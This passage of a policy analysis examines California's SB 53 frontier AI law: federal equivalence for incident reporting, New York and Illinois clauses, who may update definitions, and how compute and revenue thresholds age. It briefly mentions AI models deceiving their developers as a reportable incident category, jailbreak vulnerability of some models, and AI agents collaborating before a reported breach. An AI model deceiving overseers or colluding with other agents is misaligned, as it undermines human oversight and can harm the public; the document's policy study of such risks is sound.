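NIST could meet the requirement of form most easily, since much of its work is publishing voluntary guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, advises organizations to track incidents and tell the people affected. However, it sets no deadline for reporting incidents to a government agency and does not list California's four kinds of incident. It also covers AI risks in general, including bias and loss of privacy, so its purpose only partly matches SB 53's.

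The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, works more directly on frontier models. CSIS reports that CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate their models before release. Like the Accord, these are agreements with particular companies, not general guidance. They also concern testing, and CAISI does not appear to have published any guidance on reporting critical safety incidents.

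The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) might be able to provide a qualifying federal document without waiting for Congress. A short guide could adopt California's four definitions and ask developers to report incidents to CAISI within 15 days and to send an alert within 24 hours when danger is imminent. The guide could be voluntary under federal law, because designation by California would make it binding on developers that opted in.

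### The EU Code of Practice

The EU Code has the kind of reporting rules that the federal documents lack, with deadlines that depend on the severity of the incident. Developers that have signed it must send an initial report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm, such as damage to health or property. CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any current US state law.

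Cal OES could not designate the EU's Code because it is not federal. If a model contributed to a death in California and the event was a critical safety incident, the developer would have to report it to California even if it reported to the EU's AI Office the next day. This would be true even if the EU adopted California's exact definitions and shortened every deadline to an hour.

Illinois's SB 3444 would also have accepted a developer's agreement to follow the EU's safety requirements. Under SB 53, however, the Code could qualify only indirectly. If CAISI published guidance recommending the Code's reporting rules, Cal OES could consider designating that guidance. It would then have to decide whether the Code's categories cover a model that deceives its developer without causing harm or a security breach, and whether the Code's two-day deadline can replace SB 53's 24-hour alert.

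### A rule that leaves out one kind of incident

A future federal rule might cover three of California's four kinds of incident. SB 53 requires only substantial equivalence, so some differences are acceptable, but whether the rule qualifies should depend on which kind it omits.

A federal rule that required developers to report every death or injury involving a frontier model would probably cover most incidents of California's first kind, even if it did not mention stolen or altered model weights. Cal OES could reasonably find the two rules substantially equivalent.

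Leaving out deception would be more serious, because it is the only one of the four kinds of incident that does not require actual harm, and so the only one designed to warn the state before anyone is hurt. In its findings, the Legislature called timely reporting essential for informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", but a rule limited to deaths, injuries and disasters would do little to reveal emerging risks.

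Cal OES would have good reason to refuse a federal rule that omits the deception category, because it was the only category that could plausibly have applied to the Hugging Face breach. A developer could reply that the category is so narrow that it may almost never apply, and that California would lose very few reports without it. Cal OES's conclusion that the breach did not qualify gives this reply some support.

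Cal OES probably could not fill the gap by combining two incomplete documents. The act lets it designate "one or more" federal documents "that meet all of the following conditions", which most naturally means that each document must pass both tests. The words could also mean that several documents may pass together, but then a developer might declare its intent to follow only one and avoid the duties in the other. To prevent this, Cal OES would have to require developers to follow both in its regulation.

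### The clauses in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois also have equivalence clauses, but a federal rule that qualified in California would not necessarily qualify there. All three states define a critical safety incident almost identically, although Khan notes that voluntary federal commitments, the EU Code and state laws do not share definitions or reporting formats.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The federal deference clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's. An office in the Department of Financial Services may designate a federal document by regulation, and developers must declare their intent to follow it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes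 this as federal reciprocity for incident reporting.

New York ordinarily gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred or have enough facts to reasonably believe it has. A ten-day federal rule might therefore qualify in California but almost certainly wouldn't in New York. New York also requires developers to send it a copy of each federal incident report at the same time as the original, which avoids the loss of information that California's clause allows.

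The Illinois clause is broader. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted version of SB 315, a developer that follows a designated federal document can be deemed to comply with "this Act", not just with its incident-reporting section. The conditions are correspondingly stricter:

- The federal reporting rules must be substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter. Illinois has a 72-hour deadline.
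- The document must be intended to address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act.
- It must require large developers to undergo independent audits of their risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit condition the notable addition to the California and New York model. The condition protects a duty that only Illinois imposes. According to CSIS, earlier versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluations, but legislators removed the requirement before enactment.

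The wording leaves some doubt about how much of the Illinois act a federal document could replace. If a federal rule met every condition but did not require developers to publish their safety frameworks, a developer might argue that following the rule satisfied the whole act, including the duty to publish. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reads the clause more narrowly, as deeming a developer compliant only with the corresponding requirements. That reading seems better, because otherwise a federal rule could remove duties it had no equivalent for.

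The Illinois agency also has less discretion than Cal OES. It "shall designate" qualifying federal documents on its website, while California and New York "may" designate them by regulation. If no federal document qualifies, the Illinois agency presumably has nothing to designate.

### Whether one federal rule could serve all three states

One federal rule could serve all three states, but it would have to satisfy the strictest condition on each point.

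| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline to match | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Alert for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Must the federal rule require audits? | No | No | Yes |
| What following the rule can replace | The incident-reporting section | The duty to report incidents | Corresponding duties across the act |
| Must the developer send the state a copy? | No | Yes | No |

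A rule that covers only incidents could qualify in California and New York, but not in Illinois. Suppose a federal agency adopts the four definitions, the 72-hour deadline and the 24-hour alert, but does not require audits. California and New York designate the rule, and a large developer declares its intent to follow it in both states. On 1 March 2028, the developer discovers that a model used in-house has deceived it in a way that counts as a critical safety incident but poses no imminent danger.

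The developer must report to the federal agency by 4 March and send New York a copy at the same time. It must separately report to the Illinois agency and the Illinois Attorney General by 4 March. It does not have to send California anything. The federal route therefore reduces the number of states it reports to from three to two, and it reports to the federal government either way.

The saving is small, and missing the federal deadline would violate New York's law as well as California's. Both states set a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation, but New York's rises to $3 million for later ones.

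A federal rule that also required risk assessments and audits could qualify in Illinois too. A developer could then use it to meet many of its Illinois duties.

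## Who has the power to change the definitions

Only the California Legislature can change the definitions that decide which models and companies SB 53 covers. The Department of Technology reviews them each year but can only recommend changes, and designating a federal rule would not alter the definitions.

### The yearly review

Each year the Department assesses recent evidence and reports its recommendations to the Legislature, starting by 1 January 2027. The text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* gives an aim for each of the three definitions under review:

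- *Frontier model* should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development.
- *Frontier developer* should apply to developers who are themselves at that frontier.
- *Large frontier developer* should apply to frontier developers with ample resources.

The Department must also consider several factors, including whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered. Because its task is to advise on "whether and how" to update the definitions, the Department may recommend no change. In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that recommendations could also go beyond computing power and revenue to criteria such as a model's capabilities.

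The three definitions build on each other, so if the Legislature changed the 10^26 figure, it would change what all three terms cover. Changing only the $500 million figure would affect only who has the heavier duties.

A recommendation has no legal effect by itself. If the Department recommended on 1 January 2027 that California halve the compute threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations, a company whose largest model used 8 × 10^25 would still have no duties under SB 53 the next day. The Attorney General could not sue the company for failing to report an incident. If the Department instead recommended doubling the threshold, a company whose largest model used 1.5 × 10^26 would still have to comply.

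The act does not require the Legislature to hold a hearing on the report, vote on it or reply to it. The Legislature can amend any part of SB 53 at any time, without waiting for the report. If the Department missed its deadline, the current definitions would stay in force.

The review ensures only that legislators get advice every year, and the law stays current if they act on it. Some law firms have described the review as doing more. BCLP's *From Veto to Victory* says it "ensures the regulation stays current". Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the procedure correctly, but concludes that the thresholds should keep pace with the industry.

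### The first review

The California Department of Technology collected public input for its first report through an online form with a field for each of the three definitions. Anyone could respond, but the Department said it would consider only responses received before 1 June 2026. It also planned information sessions on how to submit input.

The Department warned that it might publish every response with the sender's name, and it told people not to include confidential information. That could limit what it learns, because AI companies often keep their models' training compute secret and the Department has no power under SB 53 to demand the figures. It probably has to rely on public estimates to judge which models are at the frontier.

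In mid-May, while the form was still open, the Department's page showed no responses. It is unclear whether the Department has published any since.

The first report does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, but it is not yet due. California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists a due date every 1 January from 2027 to 2039 and no end date for the duty. As of August, it showed no filed report.

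A more ambitious review of the state's AI laws may overtake this one. In September, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which led to recommendations from the Government Operations Agency, the Department of Technology's parent agency. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced them on 18 November. The recommendations include safety standards set by the state for "all AI companies", mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The announcement did not mention the Department's review of the definitions.

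If the Legislature took up these proposals, it would have to decide which companies the new duties apply to. It could reuse SB 53's definitions, amend them in the same bill, or write new ones. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), so the Department's report may reach legislators just as they start work on a much larger bill.

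Newsom is also planning an executive order to help agencies implement new AI rules faster, as Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*. He can use an executive order to tell agencies to prepare for a new law, but not to rewrite a definition in a statute.

### How the power shrank

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the state change the bill's compute thresholds without a new statute. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, to update the thresholds for training a model (initially 10^26 operations) and for fine-tuning an existing covered model (initially 3 × 10^25).

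A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations before they took effect. Its nine members would have included people from the AI industry and the open-source community, academics, and experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity.

A newly trained model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency could not change that figure, which was adjusted only for inflation. If a company had trained a dangerous model for $60 million, the agency could not have brought it under the law, no matter how far it lowered the compute threshold.

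In his veto message, Newsom called adaptability "critical" and wrote that any effective framework had to keep pace with the technology. The expert group he then appointed, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, recommended in June 2025 that policymakers create ways to update thresholds and to replace the metrics. It did not settle whether an agency or the Legislature should make the changes.

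In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener drew on the group's work to turn SB 53 into a transparency bill for the largest AI companies, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The 8 July version placed all the main duties on a single class of company, the "large developer", and gave the Attorney General the power to update that definition. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General's regulations would have defined the term. If there were no regulations, the bill's own definition would have stayed in force.

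The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its July analysis that the bill required the Attorney General to update the definition. But the bill provided only that the Attorney General "may adopt regulations", so the Attorney General could have left the definition unchanged for years.

The July bill also restricted the regulations, which had to cover well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General found that smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to report this promptly to the Legislature and propose a response. Only a new statute could then bring those developers under the law.

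The amendments of 5 September replaced the Attorney General's power with a yearly report by the Department. The committee said this change was made "to address opposition concerns". It gave the same reason for several others, including removing mandatory audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025) also reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the tech industry.

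A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce directly criticized the updating power in July, but the committee did not say whose objection led to the change in that power. The coalition suggested, without endorsing the idea, that a legislative committee could review the definition each year. It did not ask for a report from the Department.

The change had two less obvious effects. It made the yearly review compulsory, whereas the Attorney General could have skipped it. It also dropped the duty to warn the Legislature about dangerous developers outside the frontier. In its findings, which AGORA reproduces, the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". But the act does not require any agency to tell the Legislature when that time has come.

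The federal designation clause was also added late, after the July version of the bill, which sent incident reports to the Attorney General. By 5 September, the bill sent them to Cal OES and allowed Cal OES to designate federal rules. SB 1047, by contrast, required developers to consider federal guidance and the state's audit rules to be consistent with it, but following that guidance did not excuse anyone from a state duty.

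The definition review also moved closer to federal law. The July bill required the Attorney General to consider federal thresholds. The enacted section requires the Department to align its recommendations with a definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the act's purposes.

### When a changed definition could take effect

If the Department delivers its report on 1 January 2027, an ordinary bill could not change the definitions until 1 January 2028. Under California's constitution, most statutes passed in a regular session take effect on 1 January of the following year, whether the Governor signs them in May or in October.

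A bill with an *urgency clause* avoids this delay and takes effect as soon as it becomes law. However, it needs a two-thirds vote in each house and must include the reasons the state cannot wait.

| Date | Ordinary bill | Urgency bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The Legislature receives the recommendation. | The Legislature receives the recommendation. |
| 4 January | A legislator introduces a bill. | A legislator introduces a bill. |
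| 4 February | A committee can hold the first hearing. | A committee can hold the first hearing. |
| Late April | The bill is still moving through the Legislature. | The Governor signs the bill, and the new definition binds developers at once. |
| Mid-September | The Legislature's deadline for passing bills arrives. | |
| Mid-October | The Governor's deadline for signing bills arrives. | |
| 1 January 2028 | The new definition binds developers. | |

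The wait until 4 February comes from a constitutional rule that gives the public 30 days to read a new bill before a committee acts on it. The April date assumes that the Legislature then moves as fast as it did on SB 53, whose transparency rules went from the July amendments to the Governor's signature in 83 days. But each house can waive the 30-day wait by a three-quarters vote, so a bill with overwhelming support could become law in January.

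Two other routes avoid both the two-thirds vote and the wait until 2028:

- The Legislature can pass bills related to the state budget by a simple majority, and they take effect immediately. It usually passes the budget in June. The bill would need to contain an appropriation, and the budget act would have to list it.
- The Governor can call a special session. Laws from a special session take effect on the 91st day after it ends, so a session that closed on 31 January 2027 could change the definitions from 2 May. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on independent audits of frontier AI, has urged Newsom to call one for the November recommendations, according to Newsroom America. Legislators could change the definitions there only if the Governor's call covered that subject.

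A faster change would give companies less time to prepare, because SB 53 covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. Suppose the Legislature halves the compute threshold, and a company that had $700 million in revenue the previous year has already trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations. The company would become a large frontier developer on the day the change took effect, even if it never trained another model, and would then need a published framework.

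The company would have at least two and a half months between the Governor's signature and that day under an ordinary bill, but it might have no time under an urgency bill. The Legislature could add a grace period for newly covered companies, but that would use up some of the time the urgency clause saved.

### Updating powers in the EU, New York and Illinois

The EU gave its executive body, the European Commission, the power that California withheld from its agencies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^25 operations poses *systemic risk*, and places extra duties on its developer. Article 51(3) directs the Commission to amend this threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example if algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators.

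The Commission makes these changes through a *delegated act*, a regulation that changes or supplements details of an EU law. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block a change by objecting within three months, a period they can extend by another three. They can also revoke the Commission's power to make these changes.

The Commission can also decide that a particular model poses systemic risk even though it is below the threshold. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria, which include the size of the model and its data set, its results on capability tests and its number of users. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to models that need further examination.

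If a company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and outside tests showed that it could help build a biological weapon, no California agency could bring the model under SB 53. The model would already be over the EU's threshold, and the Commission could designate it individually even if it had used only 9 × 10^24 operations.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, had no counterpart to either version of California's updating clause. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contrasted the act with the Attorney General's power in July and with the Department's advisory role in September. New York has since rewritten the act to resemble California's law.

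Agencies in New York and Illinois can designate federal documents, but that power does not let them decide which developers have duties.

The states' definitions could therefore diverge. If California lowered its compute threshold, New York's and Illinois's would stay the same. A company with a model just under the old threshold might then have to report incidents in California but not in the other two states.

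### The dispute over rulemaking

The main argument for letting an agency change the definitions is speed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, lists "SB 53 lacks updateability" among its objections to using the act as a model for federal law. It argues that a federal agency should be able to adjust which models and developers a law covers, what safety frameworks must contain and which incidents developers must report. Otherwise, Congress might set a standard and take years to correct it, even if most people agreed it was out of date.

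ARI does not make the same complaint about SB 53 as a California law. It notes that California's Legislature passes hundreds of substantial bills a year and can probably update the act when it needs to. Its objection would apply in full only if Congress copied SB 53.

Rulemaking in California also takes months. An agency normally has to take public comments for at least 45 days. The state's Office of Administrative Law then has 30 working days to review the regulation, and most regulations take effect at the start of a quarter. If an agency proposed a new threshold on 1 January 2027, the change would probably not bind developers before 1 July. An ordinary bill would take effect six months after that, but an urgency bill could take effect earlier.

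The more important advantage is that an agency does not have to assemble a majority. Legislators might agree that a threshold is out of date and still leave it alone because the issue is technical, the affected companies object, or other bills seem more pressing. SB 1047 addressed the risk of inaction by requiring new regulations every year. The July version of SB 53 would have allowed the Attorney General to do nothing. The Chamber of Commerce coalition raised this problem, noting that the Attorney General might take up the question only every five years.

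The coalition mainly argued that elected legislators should decide who is subject to the law. It warned against giving the Attorney General "unfettered or unchecked authority" over that decision and doubted that an office without technical expertise should make it. It also feared that an agency might hold back innovation by smaller developers.

Calling the Attorney General's power "unfettered" was an exaggeration, because the July bill set out what the office should consider, limited the definition to well-resourced developers at the frontier and left decisions about smaller ones to the Legislature. But the coalition had reason to question the choice of agency. The Attorney General enforces SB 53, so the same office would have decided which companies the law covered and sued those that broke it. SB 1047 had separated these roles by having one agency write the regulations, an expert board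 approve them and the Attorney General bring the lawsuits.

Predictability is another argument for leaving the definitions to the Legislature. Companies plan large training runs months ahead, and statutory changes normally take effect on 1 January, which gives them a date to plan around. But an urgency bill could take effect sooner, and an agency could offer the same certainty by delaying its regulations until the next January.

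Slow updates can also hurt the companies that the coalition wanted to protect. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross 10^26 operations, including some well behind the leaders. Orrick calls this "scope creep" and says the act addresses it through the yearly review. An agency with rulemaking power could raise the threshold to exempt those developers. Under SB 53, they have to wait for the Legislature to act, as does the public if the threshold is too high.

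In its letter, the coalition complained that a compute threshold could soon become obsolete, "requiring the law to change yet again", but it also opposed letting the Attorney General make the change. It preferred a test based on a model's risk or capabilities, which might need fewer updates. But someone would still have to decide which capabilities count and how to measure them, and those judgments could go out of date too.

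A narrower delegation could address much of the coalition's objection. The Legislature could let an agency other than the Attorney General adjust the compute threshold within a fixed range, and keep control of the choice of metric and the revenue test. A range of 5 × 10^25 to 10^27 operations, for example, would let the agency respond to changes in training without covering developers far below today's threshold. The agency would still need the expertise to choose a sensible number, and the Department of Technology's first report will give legislators some evidence of whether the department has that expertise.

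## How the compute and revenue thresholds go out of date

SB 53's compute threshold can become both too broad and too narrow. As computing gets cheaper, developers well behind the frontier will pass 10^26 operations and come under the act. Better training methods can also keep frontier models below the threshold and outside the act. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its own frontier models had stayed below it. The $500 million revenue threshold goes out of date more slowly, but it already excludes some developers that could afford the heavier duties.

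### Where the 10^26 figure came from

SB 53's compute threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, a phrase California later reused. It also directed the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and 10^26 applied only until the department set them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had settled on a replacement.

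By then, California legislators had put the number, a stopgap in a federal order, into SB 1047. They kept it in SB 53, which fixed it in state law. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was among those who recommended the number, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

The order also covered large computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) puts the cluster threshold at 10^20 operations per second. At its theoretical top speed, a cluster of that size would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations.

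Training compute is a proxy for a model's capability, which is much harder to measure. As a rule of thumb, developers can estimate compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by six. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold.

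*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that language models' ability to predict text improved in a regular pattern as training compute grew. A regulator could therefore expect a larger training run to produce a more capable model. But this expectation holds only among models trained with similar methods, and training methods keep changing.

### Rising compute and better algorithms

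Ansari reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a developer whose largest model used 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, would cross 10^26 in about 20 months. The leaders would also have increased their compute tenfold by then, so the developer would be just as far behind them but would now be a frontier developer under SB 53.

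This error burdens a small company fairly little, since it would take on only the lighter duties. The burden is heavier for a large industrial company that trains a mediocre model for its own products, because its revenue from unrelated business counts toward the threshold.

Better algorithms cause the opposite error, because developers can reach the same capability with less computation by improving a model's design, its training data or the way it learns from practice. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, including some from OpenAI and xAI. They noted that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, although US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and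 Anthropic.

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary a lot. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that they become about six times more efficient each year. Its method combines results from many tests into one capability score per model, even when models were given different tests, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. The Reason Foundation uses a much slower rate, a doubling every 16 months. OpenAI researchers found the same rate in 2020 for image-recognition systems built between 2012 and 2019, so the sixfold estimate is probably the better guide to today's language models.

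The table shows how much training compute a developer would need to match a model that originally took 10^26 operations. In the sixfold column, this amount is divided by six each year. In the other column, it halves every 16 months, which is equivalent to dividing by about 1.68 each year.

| Time since the original model | Efficiency grows sixfold a year | Efficiency doubles every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
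| None | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The required compute falls below even the EU's threshold of 10^25 in a little over 15 months at the faster rate, and in almost four and a half years at the slower one. If the Department of Technology recommended a well-chosen threshold in its yearly review on 1 January 2027 and an ordinary bill enacted it a year later, the threshold would already be six times as high as it should be at the faster rate, but less than twice as high at the slower one.

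These are averages, and neither rate has to continue. Companies also keep some of their best methods secret, so a developer outside the leading laboratories may not be able to match the figures in the table.

One compute threshold cannot track both the frontier and a fixed level of danger. In two years, a model as capable as today's best will probably no longer be at the frontier. If the definition is meant to track the frontier, as the Department's instructions suggest, it should exclude that model. But if today's best models could help someone make a biological weapon, an equally capable model would still be dangerous in 2028, however far the leading models had advanced.

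The arithmetic also doesn't show that frontier models will fall below 10^26 operations, because leading developers could use efficiency gains to build stronger models with the same compute or more.

### Anthropic's models below the threshold

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. These included models that had pushed the frontier of capabilities, and many had used "considerably less". Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

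Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, also wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, although compute was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The article was about whether AI companies could pace their progress by agreeing on limits to pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later stages of training, and not about SB 53.

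SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and other later training toward a model's compute, so whether these models fall outside the act depends on whether Anthropic's figure includes that training. A post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) links to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that it does. On that basis, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under California law.

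Anthropic had said something similar about an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to a March 2025 note (Willison, 2025), the company said that it was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Some probably were, but most of Anthropic's 2026 releases stayed under the threshold.

Kaplan did not say which models were above the threshold. The commenter Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that training had taken more than 10^26 operations for Anthropic's most powerful lines, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Claude Opus 5.5. Nesov thought Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly 5.0, had taken less. If this is right, SB 53 still covers Anthropic's strongest models but misses several that were nearly as strong.

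Outsiders can easily get a model's legal status wrong. Nesov had earlier estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 generation took about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. After Kaplan's article, Nesov considered what would follow if the true figure were a quarter of that, or 7.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

That is a problem for the Department, which has to rely largely on public estimates. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all depended on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical way to verify them. Kaplan's statement is also a company's account of its own models, and it gives no figures for them.

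A company's total spending is also a poor guide to whether its models count as frontier models under SB 53. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That money pays for experiments and for running models for customers, as well as for training. One of the world's largest buyers of computing power can therefore release mostly models that fall outside the law's definition.

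### What Anthropic has to publish about these models

If Anthropic released a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 would not require a transparency report, a published summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, or a confidential summary for the state about in-house use for that model, because all three duties apply only to frontier models.

Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer. Its revenue is far above $500 million, and a company that has trained even one frontier model can be covered. It must therefore have a frontier AI framework, but the act doesn't require the framework to cover models other than its frontier models.

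Incident reporting has the same gap. If thieves copied the model's weights and used the model in a cyberattack that killed 60 people, section 22757.13 would not require Anthropic to tell Cal OES. This is because all four kinds of critical safety incident must involve a frontier model, either directly or through the definition of catastrophic risk. A federal reporting rule with broader coverage could still require a report.

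Anthropic publishes safety information about models below the threshold. It released a system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, months before SB 53 became law. The card included tests of whether the model could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic also published a system card for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that Nesov guessed were below 10^26. If that guess is right, SB 53 did not require the card.

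The public may therefore have lost little information so far, but Anthropic provides much of that information voluntarily. The company could publish a shorter card next time, or none, and the Attorney General could not seek a penalty for a missing transparency report. The act's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk probably wouldn't apply to claims about such a model either, since the definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models.

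Anthropic's own framework might fill part of the gap. If Anthropic promised in it to do a risk assessment for every major model, the Attorney General could argue that skipping one violated the duty to comply with the framework. Anthropic could reply that this duty covers only frontier models, and the act does not clearly settle the question.

A competitor that had never passed 10^26 operations would have no duties under SB 53, even with billions of dollars in revenue and a model as capable as Anthropic's. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will deliberately stay just below the threshold. As algorithms improve, a developer gives up less capability by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. Nothing in Kaplan's article suggests that Anthropic limited its training to avoid the law, and Anthropic would have gained little by doing so if it publishes system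 cards anyway.

Two companies could also create a frontier model without either becoming a frontier developer. The definition on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. If one company releases an open model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the result is a frontier model at 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither company used that much itself. The Attorney General could argue that the first company's operations count toward the second's total, though the wording seems to favor the second company.

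### Compute spent when people use a model

SB 53's compute threshold includes the operations used to train a model but not those used to run it (inference compute). But a developer or customer can often get better results from the same model by letting it reason longer, try a problem many times, or work in a team of agents with access to tools.

In a hypothetical example from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 if the model can make many attempts or reason at greater length. The example shows how a developer could shift computation from training to inference, which SB 53's total omits. Ansari found the same omission in the EU's AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the UK's emerging code of practice.

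Inference compute would barely affect the total even if California counted it for each task. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. If a model with 100 billion parameters processes 10 million tokens while trying to break into a computer system, it uses about 2 × 10^18 operations. A thousand such attempts would use only 0.002% of the 10^26 threshold.

Extra attempts probably help most where success is easy to check. An agent attempting a break-in can tell whether it worked, so it can keep trying until it succeeds. A person following a model's instructions for making a pathogen may need weeks in a laboratory to discover a mistake. Leaving inference compute out of the compute threshold therefore seems more serious for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

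The boundary between training and use is somewhat arbitrary. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer uses the results to adjust its weights. SB 53 counts that computation toward its compute threshold. It doesn't count the computation used when customers later have the model make the same number of attempts and pick the best one, although both methods can produce a better answer.

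This uncounted activity is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This estimate of capacity does not measure how dangerous the agents are.

The Hugging Face breach shows why it matters how people run models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating before the attack. The models' training compute would have been the same if each agent had worked alone.

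A developer can address this in its risk assessment for a model above the threshold, for example by testing how well teams of agents carry out cyberattacks. But a model trained with less than 10^26 operations needs no such assessment, however much compute people use to run it.

### The faults of the revenue threshold

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators added a revenue test, initially set at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Revenue is a reasonable sign that a company can afford compliance staff, but a poor sign of how much it can spend on training.

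A laboratory that raises $5 billion from investors, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells nothing is a frontier developer, but not a large one. If it uses the model only in-house, it does not have to publish anything about the model or send summaries of the model's risks to the state.

Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is this kind of business. According to Reuters, it had raised $1 billion by September 2024 and planned to sell no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. There is no public evidence that it had trained a frontier model by then, but if it did so without earning revenue, it would have only the lighter duties.

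Counting affiliates' revenue only partly solves the problem, because an investor that does not control a start-up is not its affiliate. A start-up could therefore take billions of dollars from a large technology company and still count as small. A proposed state ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, included capital raised and research spending in its criteria, along with revenue.

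The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If a developer earned $100 million in 2026, passes $500 million in March 2027 and ends that year with $4 billion, it becomes a large frontier developer only on 1 January 2028. In the nine months between, it could release several frontier models with only the basic transparency reports. Conversely, a large frontier developer whose revenue collapsed in January 2028 would keep the heavier duties until the end of that year.

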